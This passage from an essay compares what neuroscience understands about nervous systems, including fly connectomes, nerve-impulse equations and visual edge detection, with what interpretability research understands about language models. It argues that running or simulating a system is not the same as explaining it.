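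*Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome* (Berg, Beckett and colleagues, September 2026) maps a male fly's central nervous system, including the nerve cord, which connects the brain to the muscles. The map has over 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections, according to *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026). That is about as many connections as the smallest version of GPT-2 has weights. Januszewski and Jain, who worked on the map at Google, also describe new data that combine the wiring and activity of the same young zebrafish. Neither the worm's wiring diagram nor its signalling atlas provides both.

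### Simulation without explanation

A simulation of a nervous system can work without explaining it, or even without being faithful to it. In 2026 the company Eon Systems announced that it had "uploaded" a fly and released a video of a simulated fly brain controlling a simulated body. The Transmitter's *'Digital sphinx' raises questions about connectome models* reports that Bing Wen Brunton and her team responded by connecting a simulated worm's nervous system to a fly's body. They trained an artificial network to translate the worm's signals into leg movements, and the fly walked realistically.

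Worms have no legs, so the wiring can't have contained instructions for using them, and the trained network must have produced most of the walking. Srinivas Turaga, one of Lappalainen's co-authors, told The Transmitter that any random network connected to the body in this way might produce a walking fly. Philip Shiu, who now works at Eon, agreed that its fly is not a full copy. After the male connectome appeared, people posted videos of a virtual fly playing the game Beat Saber. The fly's creator said it was overtrained on one song, and Mineault notes that it hardly uses what it sees.

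The sphinx doesn't discredit the two fly models from 2024, because they made predictions about particular neurons that other experiments could contradict, and they became less accurate when the researchers scrambled or removed information about the real fly. But biologists understand the two circuits to different degrees. For feeding, the simulation identified 47 neurons that respond to sugar and can trigger the proboscis, 14 of which also seem necessary. That reduces a brain of 127,000 neurons to a circuit small enough for a person to study. For vision, the trained network predicts what many neurons do, but someone still has to explain why those neurons together detect movement.

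Biologists know the general principle by which neurons can detect the direction of movement. A cell receives signals from two neighbouring points in the eye, with a delay on the signal from the left point. A spot moving right reaches the left point first, so the delay makes the two signals arrive together, and the cell responds to the combination. When a spot moves left, the signals arrive separately. Researchers proposed this idea long before anyone had a connectome, though biologists have disputed exactly how the fly's neurons carry it out.

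Seung (2024), in *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram*, expects that researchers will commonly know far more about a nervous system's structure than its function. He predicts from wiring alone that six types of neuron in the fly's visual system detect the orientation of lines, a prediction that experiments can now test. Developers of language models have known far more about their models' structure than their function from the start. They don't need to build a simulation because the model already runs on a computer, but almost nobody thinks that being able to run it means they understand it.

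### Mechanisms that neuroscientists have found

One of the best explanations in neuroscience is that of the nerve impulse. In 1952 Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley described it with equations based on measurements of a giant nerve fibre in squid. For the current that sodium carries across the cell's membrane, they wrote

current = g × m³ × h × (V − E)

Here V is the voltage across the membrane and E is the voltage at which sodium would stop flowing. The constant g sets the largest possible flow. The variable m describes how far the paths for sodium have opened, and h describes how far they remain unblocked. Both run from 0 to 1. When the voltage rises a little, m rises too. If m goes from 0.05 to 0.5, m³ becomes a thousand times larger. Sodium rushes in and raises the voltage further, which raises m again. Shortly afterwards, h falls as the sodium paths become blocked, and potassium flows out,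 so the voltage drops back.

In the terms Bushnaq uses for language models, Hodgkin and Huxley had found the engine of the nerve impulse. They calculated from their equations that an impulse should travel at 18.8 metres per second, and measured 21.2, decades before anyone had seen the proteins that let ions through the nerve's membrane.

Neuroscientists can also explain how the eye begins to find edges. Suppose each cell in a row outputs the brightness it detects minus the average detected by its two neighbours. If the brightnesses are 2, 2, 2, 8, 8, 8, the four middle cells output 0, −3, 3 and 0, so only the two cells at the boundary respond. Cells in the retina do something similar. In the visual cortex, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found cells that respond to edges at a particular angle, and suggested that each combines signals from cells arranged in a line. Image-recognition networks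 also learn edge detectors, and combine them into the curve detectors that researchers rebuilt by hand.

The fly's sense of direction is a slightly larger example. A ring of neurons in its brain acts as a compass, with activity concentrated at one place on the ring. When the fly turns, connections between the neurons move the activity around the ring to match. Theorists proposed rings like this in the 1990s to explain how rats keep track of direction, about twenty years before anyone observed one working in a fly.

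Nobody has a comparable account of how a person produces a sentence. In 1861 Paul Broca described a patient who could say little except "tan" and had damage to the left frontal lobe. Since then, neuroscientists have learned a lot about which brain areas people need for speech, and recordings during brain surgery have revealed neurons whose activity reflects the sounds of the word a person is about to say. But nobody can trace how the activity of neurons determines which words a person says and in what order.

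| | Brains | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| One unit | Equations for the nerve impulse, though a whole neuron is more complicated | Simple arithmetic that people know exactly |
| A simple pattern | How cells in the eye respond to edges | At least in small models, how attention finds a word that followed the current one earlier |
| A short calculation | How a fly keeps track of its direction | Much of how a model adds two-digit numbers |
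| A sentence | Which areas matter, and some neurons active before a word | Some words a model plans ahead, but not how it composes the rest |

The two columns are surprisingly similar, given that researchers have much better access to language models than to brains. Language models are better understood in the first row because people designed their units. They may also be better understood in the last, since researchers can change a planned rhyme from "rabbit" to "green" and watch the line change with it. But neuroscientists have had over a century, while most work on the insides of language models dates from the past few years. *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer* (2014) argues that neuroscience discovers many effects but has no strong standard model of how they follow from mechanisms, and the same is largely true of interpretability.

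### Where the comparison breaks down

A language model falls between the microchip and the brain because it is only partly designed. Engineers designed its architecture, but nobody designed what its weights do. Jonas and Kording could check their results against the chip's documented modules, but nobody has a list of a language model's modules, and it may not have clearly separated ones.

Evolution imposes a limit on brains that training doesn't impose on models. A fly inherits much of its wiring, so its genes must describe how to build it. Naming one of 166,000 neurons takes about 17 bits, so a plain list of where each of 125 million connections goes would take up around 270 megabytes. The fly's whole genome holds about 45. The inherited part of the wiring must therefore follow rules much shorter than the list, such as the repetition that Lappalainen and colleagues used in their model of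 the eye. A language model starts from random weights and learns from terabytes of text, so it has no such reason to be regular. (Short rules for growing a brain might still be useless for explaining it, much as AlphaZero's short recipe doesn't explain its moves.)

Brains also have relatively few connections for their number of neurons. Lappalainen and colleagues found that wiring is more likely to reveal what a network's neurons do if the connections are sparse. Language models trained with most weights at zero are likewise easier to interpret than ordinary ones, which are densely connected. Neuroscientists may therefore have an easier system to explain in this respect, even though they know less about it.

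Language models are also easier to experiment on than brains. A brain changes with everything it does, whereas a model's weights stay fixed while it answers. Researchers can repeat an experiment on a model and get the same result, or change one thing and know that nothing else has changed. If they can't explain the model's behaviour, they can't blame noise, fatigue or learning, as neuroscientists can when they fail to explain an animal's.

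Finally, no one knows the brain's learning rule. Biologists have found that synapses can grow stronger or weaker depending on when the neurons on either side fire. They understand learning well in a few circuits, such as one in the hindbrain of the elephantnose fish, where neurons learn to predict sensory signals. Januszewski and Jain say that a new study, which their team contributed to, gives the most complete mechanistic model of learning in any vertebrate's brain. But no one knows how a child's brain determines which of its trillions of synapses to change when the child corrects a mistake in grammar. Developers of language models already have the kind of learning rule that Lillicrap and Kording advise neuroscientists to look for, but knowing it hasn't enabled them to explain how a trained model composes a sentence.
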